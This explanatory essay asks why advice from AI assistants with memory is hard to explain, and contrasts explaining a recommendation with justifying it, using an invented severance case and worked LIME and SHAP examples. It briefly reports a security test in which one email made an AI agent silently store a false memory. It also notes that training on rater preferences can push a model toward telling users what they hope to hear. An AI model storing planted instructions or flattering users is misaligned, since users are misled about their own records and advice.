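# Why advice from a model trained on vast personal and public data is hard to explain, and what an explanation would have to show

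## What the adviser is and where its information comes from

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up and draft text, and also ask them what to do, such as whether to take a job or sell a house. An *adviser* is an AI model that recommends a decision, which a person then accepts or rejects. The models behind these assistants are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use those patterns to write new text. A model's *training corpus* is the text and other data it learns from. The leading assistants also have a *memory*, a store of facts about the user that the system gives the model in later conversations.

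Advice from such a system is hard to explain partly because it draws on both the corpus, which is mostly public and far too large for anyone to read, and the memory, which is private and tiny by comparison. Explaining the advice means giving an account of what produced it, which is different from justifying it, or giving reasons to think it is good.

Maria is an invented example. She is 58, and her employer has offered her a severance package worth a year's pay. She asks her assistant whether to accept. The assistant has stored 40 items about her, including her age, the size of her mortgage, her husband's heart condition and a note that she is thinking about early retirement. The note is wrong. Maria once asked about early retirement on behalf of her sister. The assistant answers yes and gives a few paragraphs of reasons.

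Four kinds of data can influence that "yes": the public corpus, personal data in that corpus, human preferences the developer used in later training, and facts the system supplies when Maria asks.

### The public corpus

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that" a model might give "participants" 8%, "women" 6% and "students" 3%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most systems pick partly at random, weighted by the probabilities,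 so Maria could ask the same question twice and get different answers.

The *log-probability* of a token is the logarithm of its probability. For "participants" it is about −2.53 and for "students" about −3.51 (natural logarithms); a certain token would score 0, and less likely ones lie further below. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and the score of a whole sentence is a plain sum:

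log P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Log-probability also captures shifts that don't change the wording. Suppose the model gives "yes" a 70% chance of being the first word of its reply to Maria, and 60% when someone removes one of her stored facts. The reply may well begin with "yes" both times, but the log-probability drops from −0.36 to −0.51.

The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, software hides the rest of a passage, has the model predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the actual token. The error is the negative log-probability of the correct token. The software then changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable and moves to the next position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6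 trillion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens. A person reading five tokens a second, roughly normal reading speed, would need about 209,000 years without stopping to read them all.

Training adjusts the same set of weights over and over as the model processes new documents, and the weights keep no record of which documents shaped them. Maria therefore can't inspect them to find out where a piece of advice came from. Researchers can try to trace an output back to particular documents, but the result is an estimate.

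Developers' descriptions of their corpora help only a little. The report on *Motif 3* (2026) is fairly open by the standards of the field. The model's corpus has about 12.5 trillion tokens. General web pages form the largest part, followed by scientific and technical material, program code, mathematics and machine-generated question-answer pairs. About 70% of the corpus comes from a named series of public datasets, including a legal collection, but the developers say their list of sources is incomplete. Barolo explains that makers of proprietary models usually disclose the number of tokens, the main sources and the date at which collection stopped, but not the detailed composition. Companies that publish a model's weights often withhold the data too.

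A few projects do release everything. Dolma, one published corpus, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Anyone can search Dolma for a phrase, but reading all of it would take about 19,000 years at the pace above.

Data collection for *Motif 3* stopped in March 2026, so a later change in the taxation of severance pay could reach Maria's advice only through a web search or something she typed.

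### Personal data inside the corpus

A crawl of the public web collects personal data even if the developer isn't looking for it, including forum posts about losing a job at 55, personal blogs and CVs. Maria's own old posts may be in the training data. Accounts from strangers who described what happened after they took a package are more likely to matter, because there are many of them and the strangers' situations resemble hers. These accounts may have helped make "yes" more probable, but nothing in the answer would identify them.

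Conversations with assistants can also become training data. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a particular setting on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. A fact that Maria can find and delete in the assistant's memory can therefore also end up in the model's weights, where she can do neither. Deleting the memory entry stops the assistant from using it to personalise later responses, but does not undo training that has already happened.

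### Human preferences

After training on its corpus, a model can continue text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers train it further. In a common method, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model (a *reward model*) to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts the main model's weights so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

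Several rounds of training can separate an adviser's answers from any single judgement that shaped them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each expert learns first from selected examples and then by trial and error, scored by reward models tuned to particular criteria of success. A single unified model then learns to imitate the experts, so any preferences built into a reward model pass through both an expert and the unified model before they reach the user.

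These preferences could affect Maria's answer even if no document about severance did. If raters tended to favour a clear verdict over "it depends", the model would lean towards clear verdicts, and if they liked agreement, it would lean towards the answer she seemed to hope for. The developer may have kept the ratings, but Maria has no list of them, and their effect on the model is again a change in its weights.

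### Facts supplied at the moment of asking

The model's weights stay the same while Maria types. Her question goes into the *context window*, the stretch of tokens the model can process at once, and the system places stored facts alongside it. Forty short notes, which Maria could read in a few minutes, take up perhaps a thousand tokens. They fit easily, since the context window of DeepSeek's model holds a million. In very long contexts, though, position can matter. Barolo notes that models often attend more to material at the beginning and end than in the middle.

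Giving the model such facts is meant to improve its advice, and it often does. In OpenAI's own demonstration, *Dreaming*, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, but with memory it names a part that fits the user's camera housing.

Besides memory, OpenAI lists several other sources, including past chats, standing instructions from the user, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Stored details can also shape the wording of a web search. In Maria's case, the mistaken note could add "early retirement" to a search for advice on severance, and the results would seem to confirm the note.

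This route leaves the best record of the four. A ChatGPT user can open a summary of remembered information, and a panel named Sources below a personalised answer may list the chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. The panel also doesn't show how much each item contributed.

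Other people can also write to the record. Clubic reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude peuvent se mélanger les pinceaux* that security researchers showed a single email could make an AI agent with access to the user's inbox store a false memory, with no sign of it in the visible reply. The agent's maker disputed the test set-up, arguing that its documentation recommends handling untrusted messages through a separate reader without memory tools.

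### What ChatGPT stores about its users

The most detailed evidence on memory in use comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its 80 participants, regular ChatGPT users recruited through an online platform, obtained their chat histories under the right of access in European data protection law and donated them for research. Of these participants, 65 had memory entries, with 2,050 in total, or about 32 each. In a larger collection, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found 12,112 entries among 766 users, or about 16 each. Maria's 40 entries are therefore high but plausible.

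In the smaller study, ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues got this figure by searching the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases. The search would have missed requests that used different words, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the figure much.

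Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. Most of it concerned desires, while intentions, emotions and beliefs were much less common. One entry recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", and a note like that could affect an answer to Maria. Some 28% of entries contained personal data in the legal sense, and 7% fell into the specially protected categories, most often health, although OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. The entries were labelled by a language model, which agreed with the researchers' own labels 93% of the time on psychological content but only 74% on personal data, so the 28% figure is less reliable than the 52%.

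The paper reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said, but this figure is weak evidence of accuracy. It is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The share is 47% when the comparison is limited to the message that triggered the memory. A better test used a language model to rate whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories got low ratings because the model had no access to files that users had uploaded. Others went beyond the evidence, such as one recording that a user likes Nirvana when the user had asked for bands like Nirvana.

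At those rates, three or four of Maria's 40 facts would have weak support or none. Support in the conversation is also an easy standard to meet. Maria did ask about early retirement, so a judge comparing the note with the chat might well count the note as supported.

The study's sample was small and covered one product, which at the time stored memories as a list of separate items. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a system in which a background process reads across many conversations and keeps rewriting a synthesis of them. The company said it made the change because saved memories become outdated and eventually wrong. Windows Report noted in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* that accuracy over time on OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, which still leaves much room for error. Users now review a summary instead of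 a list, so the record they see is less precise.

A chatbot can misapply what it remembers about a user. The Hindustan Times article *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes how Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated so that it would leave her out of a travel plan. When he later asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that he might be overstretched because of the divorce, and when he complained about a day at work, it attributed his stress to the divorce too. The stored fact was true, but the chatbot supplied the connection to his new questions. Del Rosario noticed only because the replies mentioned the divorce. If it had influenced the suggestions without being mentioned, he would have had nothing to object to.

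### Why size and variety each cause trouble

Nobody can check Maria's advice by reading everything the model learned from, because there is too much of it. Reading a sample would show what the corpus is like, but not which parts mattered to the answer she got. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from a user's chat history, so a heavy user's personal record may also become longer than she would care to read.

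Sources this varied often conflict. A web corpus will contain union leaflets, personnel departments' guidance and newspaper columns on whether to take a package, from different years and countries and under different laws. Patterns that are common in the data become common in the output, as Barolo points out, and training does not judge which source is right, so an outdated rule repeated on thousands of pages can outweigh a correction that appears on ten. Memories conflict as well. Clubic describes how a chatbot's memory can hold both a user's old and new religious views and confuse a later conversation. Maria's record might hold a wish to clear the mortgage before she stops working next to the note about retiring early, and she couldn't tell from a bare "yes" which one had more influence on the answer.

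Variety also means some of the evidence is private. When a ChatGPT user shares a conversation through a link, the memory Sources are not included. If Maria sends her conversation to an employment lawyer this way, the lawyer sees the recommendation and its stated reasons, but not the notes that may have shaped them. She could copy out the notes, but then she would have to disclose her husband's heart condition to get her own severance terms checked.

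## The difference between explaining a recommendation and justifying it

An *explanation* of the "yes" that Maria received describes what produced it, while a *justification* gives reasons and evidence that the recommendation is a good one. A justification can be sound even if none of its reasons played any part in producing the advice, and an accurate explanation may reveal that the advice rested on something absurd.

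### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers draw the same distinction between *motivating reasons* and *normative reasons*. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved an agent to act or advise. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not it moved anyone.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood at a donation van visiting his university because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to find out explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, because he knew his doctor could have run the same test without putting anyone else at risk.

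The same distinction applies to Maria's case. If the "yes" depended on the note that she is thinking about early retirement, the note belongs in the explanation but not in the justification, because she has no such plan and a falsehood can't count in favour of anything. If her employer were secretly preparing to close her department, that would be a strong normative reason to accept, but it couldn't be part of the explanation unless the model's training or context contained some hint of it.

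A language model may not have motives, and Babic and colleagues doubt that machines have any that people could readily discern. For an adviser, a weaker sense of motive is enough. A consideration influenced the adviser if the recommendation, or its probability, would have been different without it. By this definition, a stored fact can influence the adviser without changing its answer, and we don't have to decide whether the model holds beliefs.

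Some causes are not reasons of either kind. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes Aruna, who fails to collect her friend from the airport because she is ill. Her illness caused the failure, but she did not act on it as a reason. The partly random choice of each token is the same sort of cause, and a full explanation of Maria's answer might have to include it.

A justification looks quite different. With invented figures, part of one for Maria could run as follows. She means to work until 65, which is seven more years. If she accepts, she receives a year's pay, spends a year looking for work and then earns 60% of her present salary for six years. That comes to 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.6 years' pay. If she refuses, and the employer cuts her job after *t* years with no compensation, she faces the same year's search and the same lower salary afterwards:

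t + 0.6 × (6 − t) = 3.6 + 0.4t

The two totals are equal when t is 2.5, so accepting pays better if Maria expects the job to last less than two and a half years. The calculation leaves out tax and everything she cares about besides money. But she can check it without knowing anything about the model, and it would be just as good if the model had never done it.

### How claims are discovered and how they are supported

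In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone came to think of a claim, and the context of justification, which is how the claim can be supported. A standard illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. The dream is part of the context of discovery, and chemists can weigh the evidence for the ring without knowing about the dream.

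Reichenbach's distinction is about claims, whereas advice recommends an action. Even if evidence established exactly what the package is worth and how long people Maria's age take to find work, it would not settle whether she should accept, because that also depends on what she wants.

What brings an idea to mind is also different from the reason for acting on it. A newspaper article she saw on the train might lead a human adviser to think of severance terms, but her motivating reason for recommending the package would be the sum above.

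Finally, chemists had no further use for Kekulé's dream once they had the evidence. Maria still has reason to care how her assistant reached today's answer, even if the evidence supports it, because she will keep asking for advice and whatever produced this answer may help produce the next one.

### Four test cases

A recommendation or decision can have an explanation, a justification, both or neither.

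Suppose a short, public rule ranks patients who need a donor organ, using only factors that doctors and the public accept as relevant and weighing them sensibly. A patient's place in the queue is then both explained and justified, because he can see how the rule produced it and why the rule is a good one.

Babic and colleagues add a clause to such a rule that lowers a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. The rule is as transparent as before, but the new clause has no justification. Anyone who understands the rule can see that part of it is arbitrary, and trusts it less as a result.

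A recommendation can be justified without being fully explained. Paracetamol relieves pain, and doctors have recommended it for decades without fully understanding how it works. Babic and colleagues cite a 2010 paper for this gap in understanding, which later pharmacology may have narrowed. The example still holds if it has, because the recommendation was already good before then.

**Neither explained nor justified.** In another of their examples, an opaque system ranks 100 patients for kidneys. It gives the first 50 places to the White patients, who are all in their fifties and in poor health, and the rest to the Black patients, who are all in their twenties or aged 30 and in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. Nobody can tell him how the system arrived at this, and Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify it. The case is less clear than they suggest, because someone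 might defend the order as treating the sickest first. But that defence would need an argument for putting sickness ahead of expected benefit, and nobody has given Tom such an argument.

### The argument that justification is enough

The sports car shows that understanding a system is not sufficient for trusting it, and paracetamol shows that it is not necessary. Babic and colleagues build on these two results. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

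1. People can trust a model's output if the model is reliable and there are good reasons for what it recommends.
2. People can establish both of these without knowing the process behind the output.
3. The usual methods for explaining complex models after the fact do not reveal that process anyway.
4. Explanation is therefore not required, and people affected by a model's decisions should have a right to a justification instead.

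In the first premise, "trust" can mean the trust people feel or the trust they ought to feel. The argument depends on the second meaning, where reliability and good reasons make trust deserved. Babic and colleagues point out that the public would not trust an approved drug if it believed the regulator had no interest in safety, but that is a fact about the trust people feel, which advertising can also produce.

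They support the second premise with the example of paracetamol and an analogy from law. In many American appeals, the appeal judge accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She doesn't investigate what actually caused his decision. He may be a former prosecutor who favours the police, but the appeal depends on his written opinion. Several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result, and even the judge who made a judgment may not know its true causes.

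Babic and colleagues admit one exception in a footnote: evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. It is hard to see why it should if only the quality of the stated reasons counted, since a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion. The most likely answer is that an appeal court leaves a good deal to the trial judge, such as whether a witness was believable, and can defer to him on those points only if his judgment was honest. The bribe therefore weakens the justification on the points the appeal court could not check.

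The third premise concerns *post-hoc explanations*, which are computed or written after training for a model that was not built to supply them. Leading methods such as LIME and SHAP describe a complex model's individual predictions in simpler terms. Babic and colleagues regard the results as rationalisations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's panel report *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* records Babic comparing them to a court clerk's claim that a judge refused a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The claim fits that case but reveals nothing about the judge's reasoning.

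An alternative is to replace the opaque model with one simple enough to read. Babic and Cohen's earlier paper, *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023), recommends this where appropriate and accepts that the simpler model may be somewhat less accurate. The 2026 paper still favours simple models for critical decisions but expresses doubt that they can do the work of large models trained on text or images.

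The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The third is a response to anyone who grants that an explanation isn't strictly necessary but would still like one. It is also narrower than it may seem, because showing that a fitted approximation misses the process doesn't show that every investigation would. For example, someone could delete the note about early retirement, ask Maria's question again many times and compare the answers. This would test one possible cause directly without requiring a description of the rest of the model.

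### How justification would work in practice

Babic and colleagues don't object to justifications produced after a decision, since a normative reason doesn't need to have played a part in making it. But the results of acting on a justification can undermine it. In their example, a health service in a flu outbreak treats the sickest patients first, then discovers that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. If the White patients really are sicker, the justification still holds. If doctors are missing illness in Black patients, the rule isn't getting treatment to the sickest patients first. The service has to find out why the imbalance arose before it knows whether it can still defend the rule.

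A decision-maker may need to justify a procedure over time as well as its outcomes. Suppose the service reacts by switching to serving the poorest patients first, most of whom are Black. The totals may now look balanced, but the service has changed its principle halfway through and owes people an account of the change.

They do not think every decision calls for a justification. Demanding one for each trade by a high-frequency trading program would make no sense, but decisions about scarce goods such as medical care do call for one. For decisions in between, people might be able to apply for a justification, much as they can appeal. A duty to justify is useful because it forces decision-makers to commit to a statement that others can attack. It also makes them stop and think, and shows respect for people who have lost out.

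They are sceptical about automating the task. Facts alone don't settle which ethical principle should win, and a machine could learn what most people approve of without learning what is right. On this view, the paragraphs of reasons under Maria's "yes" only list considerations that may favour accepting. A person still has to judge whether those considerations are true and how much they matter.

### Advice that is right for a reason that will not last

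Advice can turn out well for a reason that fails in the next case. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses a model trained to predict complications from pneumonia, which learned to associate asthma with a *lower* risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthma patients watched their breathing and came to hospital early, and staff who considered them high-risk treated them faster. A test on past records would have counted the model's low-risk predictions as correct. But if a hospital had relied on those predictions to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

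Something similar could happen to Maria on a smaller scale. The wrong note about retirement might make the assistant more likely to say "yes", which happens to be right because her job is about to disappear anyway. If she asks next spring whether to take a demanding new post, the same note might make it more likely to say "no".

Babic and colleagues can respond that the pneumonia model was never reliable in the sense their first premise requires. A model has to be reliable in the conditions where people will use it, and past records don't establish that. That is fair, but it makes the second premise harder to satisfy. Someone has to know which new conditions to test, and the quickest way to find out is often to learn what the model relies on. The pneumonia researchers saw the danger because they could read the asthma rule in the model. The objection bears on whether Maria should rely on the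 assistant again, not on whether a single piece of advice is justified.

Being able to read a model's rule doesn't always let people judge it either. Selbst and Barocas distinguish *inscrutable* models, which people can't understand even when they inspect them, from *nonintuitive* models, whose rules people can read but can't make sense of. Doctors knew at once that the asthma rule was dangerous. If the model had instead linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer, they would not have known whether to discard the link or treat it as a discovery. In one real example, employees who had installed their own web browser were found to stay in their jobs longer. People quickly invent a story to explain such a pattern, and the story may be wrong. Selbst and Barocas conclude that explaining a model is necessary but not sufficient for judging it, and that people also need records of how its developers built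 it and what alternatives they rejected.

### Contesting a decision

If a justification may cite reasons that played no part in a decision, an institution could answer every complaint with respectable reasons and never disclose the real ones. People who want to challenge a decision seem to need the real reasons for it.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, meaning people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, adapt to the rules and get mistakes corrected. One of her cases is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues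 that most applicants have no one like his father to help them, and can't tell that anything is wrong unless they know why an employer considers a test relevant.

In another case, the Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had claimed too much in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would record her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight and send her a debt notice for the months when she had no income. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could dispute their notices without an explanation of their individual cases.

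Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, but says that people don't usually need the motives behind a particular decision. She also wants people to have general causal information about how to get a better result, and free experts to help them use it. Much of what she calls "normative explanation" is justification in the sense used here, so her view is closer to that of Babic and colleagues than it seems. *No right to an explanation*, a paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation.

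A justification can still differ from an explanation by leaving out the rule that was actually applied. Vredenburgh argues that the rule an institution cites must be at least roughly the one it applies, because people can't correct mistakes if they are given a false account. The Australian government could have given an excellent defence of recovering overpaid benefits without revealing the averaging. Justification is therefore enough only if it also covers the method.

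Vredenburgh's right to explanation applies only to hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid. Maria's assistant is not one of these, since she can ignore its advice without anybody's permission. She needs instead to be able to correct it. Selbst and Barocas doubt the value of explanations that state the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. They think these mostly teach people to play by the existing rules, and help them contest a decision only in the rare case where the data was wrong or missing. For an assistant with a memory, that case isn't rare, since a few of a user's stored facts are likely to have little or no support. A justification that listed only good reasons for accepting the advice would leave out the early-retirement note, so Maria wouldn't know to delete it.

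### Decisions that people take once

People trust paracetamol because millions of patients have used it, and many of them could take it again and see whether it worked. Maria will answer her employer only once, and if she accepts, she will never learn what would have happened had she stayed. So even she won't be able to say afterwards whether the advice was good.

An obvious objection is that a track record is evidence about the adviser rather than the particular decision. Researchers could in principle follow thousands of people who asked about severance and compare those who took the advice with similar people who did not, but the results would take years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. No regulator tests an assistant's career advice in anything like a drug trial before people use it. Babic and colleagues rely heavily on institutions of that sort to explain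 why patients can trust a medicine whose workings are obscure, but Maria has no equivalent.

Their examples also tend to involve many people. They define justifiability as a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how a system distributes expected benefits and harms, and an observer can inspect a kidney queue to see whether its distribution is justified in this sense. Nearly all the benefits and harms of Maria's decision fall on her and her husband. She has to weigh how those benefits and harms are distributed across possible futures, such as the job lasting another six months or five years.

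None of this defeats the argument, because its first premise includes good reasons as well as reliability. If the track record is thin, the reasons have to matter more. The sum about two and a half years is no less sound because Maria will use it only once. But she can't check the estimates that go into it, such as how long her job will last, so she still has to rely on the adviser for those.

### Reasons that depend on the person

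According to Babic and colleagues, whether Tom's place in the kidney queue is justified depends on society's moral commitments. Those commitments are very little help in deciding about severance. Two women with the same salary, mortgage and prospects could both be right to make opposite choices if one mainly wants to own her house outright and the other wants time with a sick husband while he is well enough to travel. A justification meant for everyone may therefore not justify the recommendation to Maria.

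This doesn't make normative reasons a matter of opinion. If Maria cares more about time than money, that is a fact about her, and it can count in favour of accepting just as a fact about her pension can. A justification could also be conditional, leaving the choice of values to her: she should accept if a free year is worth more to her than the income she risks losing. This form suits Babic and colleagues' refusal to hand value judgements to a machine.

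The difficulty comes when the assistant fills in the condition itself. An unconditional "yes" assumes some ranking of what matters to Maria, which the assistant may have taken from stored notes about her desires or from the preferences of the people who rated answers during training. She can't judge the case for accepting until she knows which ranking it assumes. That ranking also partly explains how the assistant reached its recommendation, so a usable justification for personal advice has to include at least that much of the explanation.

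### Whether the recipient's acceptance is the right test

In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) focus on the recipient. They define an explanation as a description of what actually happened in the decision process, meant to produce understanding, and a justification as reasons meant to make the decision legitimate in the recipient's eyes. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who analysed how people reach agreement through argument, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning the reasoned assent of its audience.

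Their framework has four models, each of which can serve as an explanation or as a justification. Applied to Maria, they look like this:

| Model | As an explanation of the "yes" | As a justification to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the system computed the answer | The system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | The legal or moral norms that shaped the design | The advice complies with a norm she accepts, even one that played no part in the design |
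| Expressive | The values that the designers' choices expressed | The advice serves values she recognises as her own |
| Communicative | A dialogue that helps her understand how the system works | A dialogue in which she can test the arguments and find the advice well founded |

The expressive row describes the problem of Maria's values. The designers' values may explain the advice, but her own values have to justify it, and the two may differ.

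Tajouri and colleagues apply the framework to Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. Its officials defend it as lawful, which rejected applicants mostly don't dispute. The applicants believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, so this defence doesn't address their complaint. The platform draws about 23,000 appeals a year to the regional education authorities, and many rejected candidates receive standardised replies.

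The case shows that a justification can be accurate and still fail to satisfy its audience. That doesn't mean acceptance is what makes a justification good. Some popular courses have more excellent applicants than places, so no true account of the system will satisfy all of them.

People can also accept a bad justification. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose software rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community. This sounds responsible but may hide a wish to exclude poorer or minority candidates. An applicant who believed it would accept the decision, but that wouldn't make the decision any better. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that justifications shape whether people accept or contest a decision. If they are right,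 a persuasive false justification does more harm than no justification, because it stops people from looking further.

The test is even weaker for an AI adviser, because training on human ratings may have taught the model to write reasons that people like. If so, Maria's agreement is partly a product of that training and is weak evidence of whether she should take the package.

Tajouri and colleagues sometimes use a stricter standard, describing a justification as offering reasons that "a reasonable person could accept, even if they disagree with the outcome". Under this standard, the reasons must be acceptable, whether or not anyone has accepted them. A workable version for Maria is whether she would still endorse the reasons after correcting the facts about herself and hearing the best case for refusing. Her acceptance matters in this version because it is her life and what counts depends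 on her values, but it doesn't determine facts such as how long her job will last.

### When an explanation is evidence for a justification

Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way to assess whether a decision is justified. Whether an explanation can serve that purpose depends on how much of the justification people can check without the explanation.

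Let G be the claim that the recommendation is good, J the reasons and evidence in its favour that Maria has been able to check, and E an explanation of how the model reached it. The explanation is evidence for the recommendation if it makes G more probable than J alone does:

P(G | J, E) > P(G | J)

If J were complete, the two sides would be equal. Someone who has verified every figure and knows what she wants gains no further reason to accept the advice by learning how the model reached it. Usually J has gaps, so an explanation can raise or lower the probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false fact about the user decides the assistant's advice in one case in ten, and that the advice is good 50% of the time in those cases and 80% of the time in the rest. Before Maria knows anything about the process, the chance that the advice she received is good is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 ×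 0.5 = 77%. Learning that no false fact was decisive raises it to 80%. Learning that the retirement note decided the answer lowers it to 50%.

An explanation can help justify a recommendation only if it accurately describes how the model produced it, since a convincing but false explanation would change a person's confidence for no good reason. Someone must also be able to judge whether the factors it names are good grounds for the advice. Doctors could do that in the asthma case but could not have done it in the skin cancer case.

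Sometimes a justification is itself a claim about how the decision was made, and then it needs an explanation to support it. Babic and colleagues consider defending Tom's place in the queue by saying that a fair lottery decided the order, though they doubt that a lottery is a proper way to allocate organs in ordinary times. Even if a lottery were proper, the hospital would need very good evidence that it had held one, because a fair draw would put those 50 White patients ahead of all 50 Black patients only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Maria's assistant makes the same type of claim if it tells her that it has taken her husband's heart condition into account. She can't confirm that from her pension figures or her own values. She would have to find out whether the answer changes when the condition is removed from her record.

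## Explanations computed from the facts the person supplied

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all extend the test of deleting one of Maria's facts and asking the model again. Software changes the input many times, records the model's outputs, and works out either a score for each fact or a change that would have reversed the answer. None needs access to the model's weights.

This example uses three of Maria's facts: her age, her mortgage and the mistaken note about early retirement. The other 37 stay in place throughout. The table gives invented probabilities that the reply begins with "yes".

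| Which of the three facts the model receives | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Mortgage | 34% |
| Age | 66% |
| Note | 70% |
| Age and mortgage | 60% |
| Note and mortgage | 64% |
| Age and note | 76% |
| All three | 70% |

The mortgage always lowers the probability by six points. Maria's age and the note both suggest that she is close to retiring, so including both changes the probability little more than including either one alone.

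### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates a complex one. The surrogate is local, which means it only has to imitate the complex model for inputs close to the one in question. (An auditor can also fit a surrogate across many clients, to describe an adviser's general habits.) The procedure has five steps:

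1. Write the input as a row of ones, one for each fact. Maria's is (1, 1, 1).
2. Make many altered copies by switching some of the ones to zeros at random.
3. Turn each copy back into a real prompt and record the model's output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the facts to these outputs, using no more than a chosen number of facts.

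The fit makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's, D is the distance from the original, and σ controls how quickly the weights fall.

If the weight halves with each missing fact, fitting all eight rows of the table gives 16.7 points for the note, 12.7 for age and −6 for the mortgage, plus a constant of 48.9. These add up to 72.2%, slightly more than the model's actual 70%. The scores also depend on σ. The note gets 20 points if all eight rows count equally and about 10 if only the closest rows count.

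LIME can expose bad reasons for a model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fit the model badly if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the original input.

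### SHAP

SHAP, or "Shapley additive explanations", comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Add the facts one at a time, credit each with the change in the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order. As a formula, the score of fact *i* is:

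φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of facts, and v(S) is the output when the model receives only the facts in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out fact *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S arrive before *i*. For the early-retirement note, the calculation is:

| Facts already present | Weight | Change when the note arrives | Weight × change |
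|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 40 → 70 = +30 | 10.0 |
| Age | 1/6 | 66 → 76 = +10 | 1.7 |
| Mortgage | 1/6 | 34 → 64 = +30 | 5.0 |
| Age and mortgage | 1/3 | 60 → 70 = +10 | 3.3 |
| **Total** | | | **20** |

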